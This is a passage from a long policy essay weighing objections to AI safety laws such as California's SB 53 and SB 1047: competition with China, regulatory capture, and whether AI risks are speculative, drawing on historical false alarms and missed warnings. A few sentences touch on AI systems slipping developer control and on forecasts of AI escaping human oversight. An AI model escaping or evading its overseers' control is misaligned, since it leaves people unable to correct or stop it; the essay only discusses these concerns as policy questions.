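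He overstates the second point, that investment flows towards regulated markets. This fits the BitLicense study but not the venture funding that Europe lost after the GDPR. The low cost of SB 53 is a better argument, and there is no sign of a large slowdown in AI progress since the law took effect.

#### China's own rules

Chinese developers also work under AI rules, some stricter than America's. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to file details of their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. California's SB 53 does not require developers to submit models for assessment before release.

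These Chinese rules mainly protect the Communist Party's control over information. They deal much less with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Beijing also loosened them for competitive reasons, according to scholars whom Abiri cites. The final version dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and its requirement that outputs be accurate, which no developer could have met. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

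Chinese and American officials both describe AI as a contest between their countries, and each government can cite the other's ambitions as a reason to avoid binding limits. This is an obstacle to an agreement, and it also means neither side's statements about the race are good evidence of how close it is.

#### Chips, copying and open models

Computing power explains more of the gap between the United States and China than regulation does. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The estimate shows how much larger a single American training run could be, but it compares only two sites, so it doesn't show that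 China has 7 percent of America's total computing power.

American export controls are partly responsible for the shortage. Chinese developers got around them by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, but since November 19, 2026, a rule has required licences for much of that trade. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. No American safety law has affected an American developer that much.

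Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps explain why the gap is not larger. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale" with American models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that one American official thought Washington saw distillation as the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts may be biased, since American officials have an interest in blaming copying and Chinese developers have an interest in denying it.

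If copying matters as much as the officials believe, some safety rules would protect the American lead. SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to secure their models against theft. And if Chinese developers depend partly on American models, a rule that slowed American development would also slow Chinese development, though by less.

Ion Stoica warned that foreign open models would overtake American ones within a year if SB 1047 passed. The bill failed, and Chinese open models took the lead anyway. By November 2026, American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were using them because they were cheap and good, according to a report by two Republican House committee chairs, which The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The bill might have made the American position worse, but American developers' decisions to keep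 their best models closed were probably a larger cause of the Chinese lead than safety regulation.

#### The missile gap

American politicians made a similar argument about the Soviet Union around 1960. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, U.S. intelligence agencies forecast that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Air Force, which would receive many of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates. Senator John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap". In fact, the United States had been ahead all along. Satellite photographs later showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had built, and in September 1961 the agencies estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers.

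The episode shows that fear of a rival can last for years on poor information, especially when the people estimating the threat benefit from a large one. AI developers who cite China when they oppose a rule are in a similar position to the Air Force. But outsiders can measure Chinese AI far better than they could count Soviet missiles, because Chinese companies publish many of their models. Unlike the missile gap, China's closeness to the American lead is real. It is doubtful, though, that safety rules would decide who leads.

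#### What would make the argument right

The claim that regulation sends technical leadership elsewhere could become true under a different kind of law. A cap on the computing power used for training, or a licence required before each training run, could slow the research itself, and a long pause would do so by design. The damage would be greatest if the rule bound only American developers and China could make or buy enough chips to take advantage of the delay. The state laws are far less strict than this, since SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all let a developer train as large a model as it likes.

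Government power to block releases, which Amodei has proposed, falls in between. It would delay the sale of a finished model, but the developer could still use the model internally for research. If reviews took a few weeks, they would reduce the American lead only slightly, and the delays would not accumulate. If reviews were as slow as New York's crypto licensing, developers would lose the revenue that pays for the next model, and the warning about China would deserve much more weight.

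## Do rules end up protecting large firms?

Opponents and supporters of AI safety rules both warn of regulatory capture, but they mean opposite things by it. Midha called SB 1047 capture because he expected large developers to use strict rules against smaller rivals. Critics of SB 53 use the term for large developers' success in keeping the law weak. Legislators should write fewer rules if Midha is right and stricter ones if the critics are.

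An accusation that industry has captured a rule is, on its own, poor evidence of whether it has. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (Yackee, 2022) surveyed interest groups that had worked on 41 FDA rules and guidance documents. Every group received the same definition of capture, but groups involved in the same rule disagreed about whether industry had captured it. Those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say that it had.

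### Strict rules that shut out rivals

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that an industry usually gets the regulation it wants. Only the state can forbid people to do business, and established companies can use that power to keep newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not approved a new trunk airline since 1938.

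Stigler also found signs of this in the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better and where railways mostly made long hauls, which trucks threatened little. These three factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks. Stigler accepted that government sometimes imposes a burdensome rule on an industry, but he considered this exceptional.

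Companies seldom get rules that protect them without help from other groups. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle recalled reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s and finding, to his surprise, that some companies feared he would get rid of costly ones. He compared them to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and profit when the law closes bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the same law on moral grounds, which makes it respectable. Yandle has since applied the idea to AI in the Reason article "AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism". In the AI version, safety campaigners are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers.

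The usual mechanism is a fixed cost. Suppose complying with a rule costs every company $700,000 a year, the highest estimate from Rinehart's method for the original RAISE Act. That is 0.007 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 7 percent for one with $10 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Sam Peltzman's view that the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 worked this way and drove many smaller banks out of business. But small banks had been disappearing for decades before 2010, so the reforms can explain only part of the decline.

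### Rules that industry keeps weak

A company can also gain from a regulator that does very little. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while its supervision was almost entirely nominal. He expected it to side with the railways more as it aged.

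Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it shows only what one interested lawyer predicted. They find that the other side of the debate also treats plausible claims as proven. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile companies had stopped asking for changes to the cotton dust limit once they had met it, and inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that public support, or the general difficulty of changing American rules, would explain the rule's survival equally well.

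New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition of capture as regulation repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Proving capture means showing what the public interest required, what the rule would have been without industry's influence, and that industry caused the difference. Engstrom (2013) calls this comparison a difficult counterfactual, and people who allege capture rarely attempt it. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, they often see an oil spill or a financial crisis and infer that capture must have caused it.

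At the end of their book, Moss and Carpenter distinguish two kinds of regulatory capture. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule, while weak capture makes a rule less useful than it could have been. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer. Evidence that lobbyists weakened an AI law is therefore not enough to show that the public would be better off without it.

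### Meat, cigarettes and online advertising

The American meat inspection law of 1906 is a standard example of large firms welcoming regulation. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the big Chicago packers had long favoured federal inspection. European governments had restricted American meat, and an official stamp helped the packers sell it abroad. But they fought the strict bill that Senator Albert Beveridge proposed after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed conditions in their plants. It would have made them pay for inspection and print dates on cans. Their allies in the House shifted the cost to taxpayers, at $3 million a year, and the final law required no dates.

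So the packers both supported the rule and weakened it. There is less evidence that they used it to drive out small competitors. The law covered only meat sold across state lines or abroad, so local slaughterhouses stayed outside the federal system until Congress extended equivalent standards to them in 1967. The large packers also already dominated the trade before 1906, with the help of refrigerated railway cars.

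Philip Morris is a better example of a company seeking rules that would hurt its rivals. It sold about half of America's cigarettes and lobbied for years for the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco. Its main competitors opposed the law, which critics called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law restricted advertising, which smaller brands need more than famous ones do. It also required FDA authorisation for new products but let most existing ones stay on sale. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone found in the company's internal documents that it also wanted respectability and a safer position in court.

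Philip Morris did not gain much. A decade later it still had about half of the cigarette market, but the market had shrunk. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to 12 percent in 2022, continuing an older trend.

The barrier to newcomers is easier to see in e-cigarettes, which the FDA began to regulate in 2016. By mid-2025 it had authorised 39 products under four brands, three of them owned by cigarette companies, and had rejected applications for millions of others. Many small manufacturers could no longer sell their products legally. Illegal disposable products still sold widely, so the rule protected the authorised brands less than its wording would lead one to expect.

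The best measurements concern the GDPR. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these companies fell by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small companies, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except that concentration stayed higher in advertising, the service regulators were watching most closely.

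Christian Peukert and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before enforcement of the GDPR began to six months after. They found that every web technology supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively less and increased its share of advertising and analytics.

These results support the forecast that broad rules favour large firms, at least for a while. They do not show regulatory capture, because Google and Facebook had lobbied to soften the GDPR. A website owner unsure what the law required would naturally keep the supplier with the biggest legal department. Large firms can therefore gain from a rule they fought, and a rise in their market share is weak evidence of what they wanted.

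### What the large AI developers asked for

The best evidence that AI companies wanted a barrier to competitors is Altman's May 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licences. Only a few companies could have trained such models, and licensing would have made it harder for others to join them. Critics attacked the White House's computing threshold on similar grounds that autumn. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* (2023) replied that not every safety rule is regulatory capture, and that some challengers were asking for rules too.

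When legislators wrote actual bills, the companies' positions did not match the theory.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025) | Overriding state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Supported the final deal, but preferred a federal law | In favour |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | Endorsed | Supported the final deal, but preferred a federal law | Opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium; wants a federal standard |
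| Meta | Objected | Called the signed law a positive step | The AI Alliance, which Meta co-founded, opposed it | Lobbied for the moratorium |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Said it could entrench the biggest companies | Funded a campaign against its sponsor | In favour |

Google opposed SB 1047 unless legislators amended it, and the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft and Amazon joined Meta's in pressing for the moratorium in 2025. OpenAI had more reason than almost any other company to want a barrier to newcomers, yet it opposed SB 1047, which exempted nearly every start-up. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a latecomer, backed the bill. Even Anthropic, the large developer friendliest to the bill, made its support conditional, according to The Markup, on removing the proposed Frontier Models Division, which would have reviewed developers' certificates and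 accredited auditors. A company hoping to use a regulator against newcomers would more likely have wanted to keep the division.

Contrary to Midha, the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* concludes that companies accept oversight built on their own expertise but fight binding laws. The record since 2024 mostly fits this, though Anthropic is an exception.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion about barriers from the free-market side. He writes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, and that large companies have instead exploited existing law, citing Amazon's skill in growing without breaching antitrust rules. One exception came in 2021, when Mark Zuckerberg proposed that internet platforms should keep their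 legal protection for users' posts only if they had systems for removing unlawful material, which Facebook already had.

Ball is more worried about lobbying by other industries. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could press a central AI regulator to slow products that compete with them, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. Such a rule would protect established interests, but not large AI companies.

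### Weaker duties and limits on liability

The changes to SB 53 are the clearest test of whether companies keep rules weak. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. Two of the three main amendments helped the largest developers most. One dropped the outside audits, which only those developers would have had to undergo. Another lowered the maximum penalty, which now equals 0.2 percent of revenue instead of 2 percent for a developer at the new revenue threshold. The third raised that threshold, which helped medium-sized developers. A company trying to burden its smaller rivals would have wanted the opposite changes.

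None of this proves capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, so Wiener had reason to compromise whatever the lobbyists did, and nobody knows what the law would have contained without them.

In April 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had testified in favor of an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. The bill would have protected developers that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. In July Governor Pritzker signed a different bill, the safety law SB 315.

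SB 3444 defined frontier models as those costing more than $100 million to train. Most AI bills use such a threshold to exempt small companies from a duty, but this one would have used it to limit a legal protection to large companies. A smaller developer whose model did the same damage would have faced ordinary liability. Few AI proposals have favoured large firms so directly, and this one would have done so by loosening liability law.

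Ball's plan also offers developers protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse, but on stricter terms. A developer would have to accept oversight by a government-licensed private body and meet a higher standard of care. Developers could choose among these bodies, so whether the exchange is fair depends on whether the bodies would compete to be rigorous or lenient.

### How companies influence the rules

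For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry would secure weak rules or none, and the use of rules to limit competition came up in only three sessions. One economist said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of training already keeps newcomers out.

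The interviewees named these channels of influence most often:

- setting the agenda, for example by publishing a company safety policy that becomes the model for regulation (15 of 17 sessions);
- direct lobbying, including private meetings and dinners (13);
- funding or working with academics (10);
- controlling information, such as what a model was trained on (9);
- using the status of technical experts and chief executives (7);
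- influencing the press (7).

The researchers showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which mattered, which probably raised some of the counts. The interviews also took place before the main fight over SB 1047. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy at that point. They also disagreed about what the public interest required, and named 14 different goals for regulation. The researchers collected opinions about influence, and Birhane and colleagues collected reports of it, but neither study shows how much influence changed a law.

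*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use safety work to shape the law. It points out that companies' voluntary policies describe evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Yet when governments propose binding rules, the same companies call the science of evaluation "nascent", meaning too young to legislate on. Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047 gave this as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

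Google also told the EU that open-source software should fall outside the AI Act because it was important to innovation, and the final text exempted much of it. In California, the AI Alliance asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. Yew and Judge note that "open-source" has no settled meaning for AI, so a company can claim the exemption while keeping its training data secret.

They don't argue that the safety work is useless. Their evidence is the companies' own statements, which cannot reveal motives. A test can be good enough for a company to act on but too unreliable to decide a court case. Amodei also asked for mandatory outside testing in 2026, which counts against the idea that he was only stalling. SB 53 fits their account better, because it holds companies to safety frameworks that the companies write themselves.

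Kayser-Bril (2026) goes further in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, arguing that executives talk about future catastrophe to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination. He notes that Musk and other executives called for a pause on new models in March 2023, but none of them paused. That suggests insincerity, or at least an unwillingness to stop alone. But the AI Act kept its rules on discrimination and other present harms, and most of the industry fought Wiener's bill about catastrophe.

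### Money in the 2026 midterms

Companies and investors also spent heavily on the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants light federal rules in place of state ones, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz, which holds shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife. OpenAI itself did not contribute. By February 2026 Meta had put about $65 million into its own committees for state races.

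On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. When Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future paid for advertisements against him, and a committee allied with Public First Action paid for advertisements supporting him.

These are early figures, and both sides raised more later. Money from the industry's largest investors went mainly towards pushing for weaker rules, which supports the critics of SB 53 more than it supports Midha. The figures don't show whether the spending changed any votes.

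Anthropic's spending is harder to interpret. It supported stricter rules that would bind Anthropic itself, which looks sincere. But Anthropic already does much of what those rules would require, so complying would cost it less than it would cost Meta. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a former congressional staffer, described large companies that want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors must match them. Philip Morris's opponents in 2009 were also large companies. If any AI company is using safety rules against competitors, the most likely targets are other large companies.

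### What thresholds change

A rule can shut out small companies only if it applies to them. SB 53's heaviest duties begin at $500 million of revenue, so start-ups avoid them while they are small. Stigler found that political decisions often favour small firms, because they have more influence over legislators than over a market. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8 percent.

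A badly designed threshold can still become a barrier. Ball shares Andreessen Horowitz's worry that a fixed limit on computing power will eventually cover smaller companies. SB 53 prevents this for its main duties by using a revenue test. The EU's limit of 10^25 operations has no revenue test, so the risk is greater there.

Making developers liable for models they release for free could also protect large firms, because start-ups that lost those models would have to buy access from companies such as OpenAI. This was the most plausible way for SB 1047 to protect large firms, although Meta, a large firm that released its models for free, had the most to lose. SB 53 creates no such liability.

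Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape any special rules meant to constrain them. To avoid this, he would write no special laws for new technology and leave disputes to courts under general law. But large companies also have advantages in court, since they can afford longer cases, and they can lobby for general protections from liability, as OpenAI did in Illinois.

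The two kinds of capture leave different traces.

| Evidence | If large firms use strict rules to shut out rivals | If large firms keep rules weak | AI record to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they ask for | Licences, and duties that also bind small firms | Exemptions, lower penalties, voluntary standards | Licences in 2023; mostly the second since |
| What they say in private | They want rules at least as strict as in public | They are less supportive than in public | Less supportive, according to Wei and colleagues |
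| Who must comply | Newcomers as well as incumbents | Few companies, with few new duties | Mainly the largest developers, often with duties they had already accepted |
| Who objects to strict bills | Mostly small firms | Mostly large firms | Both objected to SB 1047 |
| The market afterwards | Fewer newcomers; incumbents gain share | Little change in conduct or competition | Too early to measure |

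The record moderately favours the critics who say that companies keep rules weak, based on what companies asked for in several separate disputes. The evidence that AI safety laws shut out small rivals is weak so far. It would become stronger if large developers asked legislators to lower the revenue threshold, or if investors refused to fund start-ups about to cross it.

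## Are the risks speculative? False alarms and missed warnings

People who argue about cost, relocation and regulatory capture assume that an AI safety rule would prevent some harm. Critics who call the risks speculative question that assumption, and if they are right, even a cheap rule is a waste. Midha made the point crudely when he called fears of catastrophe science fiction. More careful opponents can question a rule's benefits without claiming that the danger is imaginary.

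### Reasons to discount a danger nobody has seen

One reason is marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a weapon with textbooks and a search engine, and a 1.1 in 1,000 chance with a chatbot's help. A rule that made every chatbot safe would remove only about 9 percent of the danger, however frightening the weapon. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its models gave a would-be weapon maker only slightly more help than existing tools, which fits this argument well.

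Opponents also argue that money and attention spent on a remote danger are not available for a present one. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that it was "very unlikely and speculative" that AI would escape control and destroy humanity, and that the idea drew attention away from more important problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates this view as a formal argument. Its main premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate and turns legislators towards future problems.

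The philosophers find little evidence that fear of extinction attracts investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains the rise better. One of the philosophers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) add in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that many rules address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can reveal toxic answers as well as dangerous knowledge. How well this answers the objection depends on the law. SB 53, for example, covers only catastrophic risk, so it does not address biased hiring tools.

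The hardest objection to answer is the one behind Pascal's mugging, that people can imagine endless dangers. Someone can always describe an equally terrible disaster that a rule might cause, such as a delayed cure or a hostile state's victory. Legislators therefore need some evidence that sets one danger apart from all the others people can imagine.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Supporters of regulation reply that waiting for evidence makes sense only when people can repair the damage. The Collingridge dilemma explains why they often can't. David Collingridge set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), with lead in petrol as one of his examples.

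In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to a new lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey. The next year Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the additive would poison the public so slowly that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before people noticed. Banning it then would have been cheap, but there was little evidence that it would harm the public. Carmakers later designed engines that depended on it, and the United States did not finish removing lead from road fuel until 1996.

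Because Collingridge distrusted forecasts, he advised governments to prefer choices that are easy to reverse and whose errors show up quickly, rather than act early on their best guess. A disclosure law that legislators can amend fits this advice fairly well. Publishing a powerful model's code fits it badly, because nobody can take back the copies people make. A detailed licensing system may also fit badly, since companies and officials build careers and departments around it.

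The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames resistance to early action on businesses that see the short-term costs and scientists who want very strong evidence before they accept that one thing causes another. A high standard of proof suits scientists, who lose little by waiting, but regulators can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a warning they act on although the danger is not real, and a missed warning is a real danger whose early signs they ignore. Demanding more proof leads to fewer false alarms but more missed warnings, so it matters how common each one is.

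### Counting the false alarms

The main attempt to count false alarms appears in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. The first volume, from 2001, described only missed warnings. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, therefore searched the literature and interviewed experts. They found 88 cases that someone had described as over-regulation, most of them from a few works on exaggerated scares. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with a confidence of at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. Their list of cases gives these totals:

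| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion; second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Not yet settled | 32 | Mobile phones; genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin; swine flu; food irradiation; southern corn leaf blight |

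Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", since only 4 of the 88 cases, about 5 percent, qualified. That figure depends on how they treated the rest. Among the 32 cases they settled as real or false, the share is 12.5 percent. If every unsettled case turned out to be false, it would be 41 percent. Adding the 11 alarms on which no government acted would raise it to 53 percent, but that would be too high because some of those alarms were justified, including one about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

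In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that an earlier version of the study, published the same year, counted highly uncertain risks as real. For example, he said, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious estimates as true values, and it took an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin had endangered them. Such criteria could classify a harmless substance as a real risk, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms.

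The Scientific Alliance's *The perils of precaution*, a critique from a British group sceptical of environmental rules, criticises the definition for leaving out scares that no government acted on and for relying on the researchers' own judgement of confidence. The first complaint matters for AI because a warning can do damage without any regulation. Fear of the MMR vaccine, for instance, led many British parents not to vaccinate their children. But the Scientific Alliance is wrong that Hansen and Tickner considered the vaccine question unsettled. They called the scare an alarm without regulation and reported that large studies had found no link to autism.

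Later evidence has supported the critics on at least one case, genetically modified organisms, which Hansen and Tickner had listed as unsettled. In 2016 the American National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research on genetically engineered crops and found no evidence that eating them was riskier than eating conventional ones. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the 88 cases differently.

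Critics of regulation had picked most of the cases as good examples of overreaction, so it is significant that few proved to be overreactions when examined. But the sample also can't show how often a new warning is false, because it consists of complaints about rules and nobody has compiled a list of all warnings. For the same reason, the study doesn't support its claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, which the agency had collected separately.

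### Wildavsky's count

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *But Is It True?* (1995). He and his students examined the science behind well-known environmental and health scares and judged most of them weak or exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner attribute seven of the cases on their list to him, and they rated none of these a false alarm. They considered acid rain, global warming, the pesticide DDT and the contaminated sites at Love Canal and Times Beach real risks. They classed Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, as a trade-off between risks, and left a 1959 scare over cranberries unsettled.

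Both sides could look at the same facts about acid rain and disagree. Wildavsky thought that it did little or no harm to American forests, crops, lakes or human health. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that most forests were not known to be suffering, but that acid rain had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east. Hansen and Tickner considered the risk real because of that damage. Wildavsky was asking whether the harm was as large as people had claimed, and he was partly right about forests. Later evidence has gone heavily against him on global warming.

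An AI warning can likewise be right about the kind of harm but wrong about its size or timing, so calling it true or false leaves out much of what a legislator needs to know.

### Swine flu

A decision to act can be reasonable even if the danger never arrives. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu strain similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of the soldiers died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

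The US government suspended its swine flu vaccination programme in December 1976, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, but officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. The government later paid $83 million in compensation.

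The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If a vaccine could have prevented losses of that size, spending $135 million made sense when the chance of a pandemic was above 2 to 3.5 percent. The real threshold was higher, because this calculation leaves out side effects and assumes that the vaccine would work perfectly. Still, the officials did not need to think a pandemic was likely to justify the spending.

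Their real mistake may have been to ignore one advisory committee member's suggestion to make the vaccine but store it until there were clearer signs of an outbreak. The minutes record no real discussion of the idea, though the head of the disease control agency apparently rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long. AI legislators could similarly pass a law in advance that lets regulators test or block a model only when specified evidence appears.

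### Four older warnings

Tobacco is a clear case of a missed warning. British and American researchers published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking was linked to lung cancer, but the American government did not issue its first major report on smoking until 1964. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century. The 1950 warning is not fairly comparable to a forecast about future AI, because doctors were already recording lung cancer deaths by then.

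The ozone warning is a closer match, since it began as theory. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. The chairman of DuPont reportedly called this "a science fiction tale". In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by roughly a third, which models of the time had not predicted. Governments agreed to cut CFCs two years later, and industry found substitutes. A warning based on theory can therefore be correct, and even too mild. But Molina and Rowland had a specific chemical mechanism that other scientists could test, whereas forecasts of AI escaping human control have no equivalent.

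Fear of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, faded within about ten years. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments because they feared creating new diseases. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and the following year the National Institutes of Health issued strict rules for the laboratories it funded. Researchers then tested the fears and found, for example, that the weakened bacteria they used survived poorly outside the laboratory. By the early 1980s, after thousands of experiments without a known case of harm, the agency had lifted most of the restrictions.

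The precautions delayed some research. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory that met the containment rules. The start-up Genentech used synthetic DNA, which the rules did not cover, and got bacteria to make human insulin first. But the delay was short and the rules were easy to loosen, as Collingridge would have wanted.

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the hardest case to score. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong on January 1. Engineers say the repairs worked. Sceptics point out that countries that spent little, such as Italy and Russia, also had few problems. Engineers can answer that those countries relied less on computers and received corrected software that others had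 paid for.

The Y2K bug was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that nobody had properly corrected miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. But the quiet New Year can't show how much of the spending on repairs was necessary, because people who supported the spending and people who thought it wasteful would both have expected few failures. A year without an AI catastrophe after a safety law will be just as hard to interpret.

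### AI warnings with dates attached

Some warnings about AI are now old enough to check. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible paragraphs, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages, and when it released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, and it delayed the full model by nine months. But OpenAI was right about the type of harm, since people have used later and better models for all three purposes.

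In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory paused, and no disaster followed in those six months. This is weak evidence against the letter, which mostly asked questions and gave no date for any harm. It did claim that even developers could not reliably control their most powerful systems, and events in 2026 have supported that claim.

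Forecasts about the 2024 elections were more specific and less accurate. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, including the AI-generated kind, as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and noted that many countries were about to vote. That month some Democrats in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Such cases stayed rare. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election misinformation its fact-checkers had examined, although the company had an interest in reporting a low figure. Two Princeton researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, studied 78 election deepfakes and found that about half were not meant to deceive.

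Lofgren had accused SB 1047 of ignoring present harms, including misinformation and deepfakes, but people turned out to have exaggerated the danger these posed to elections.

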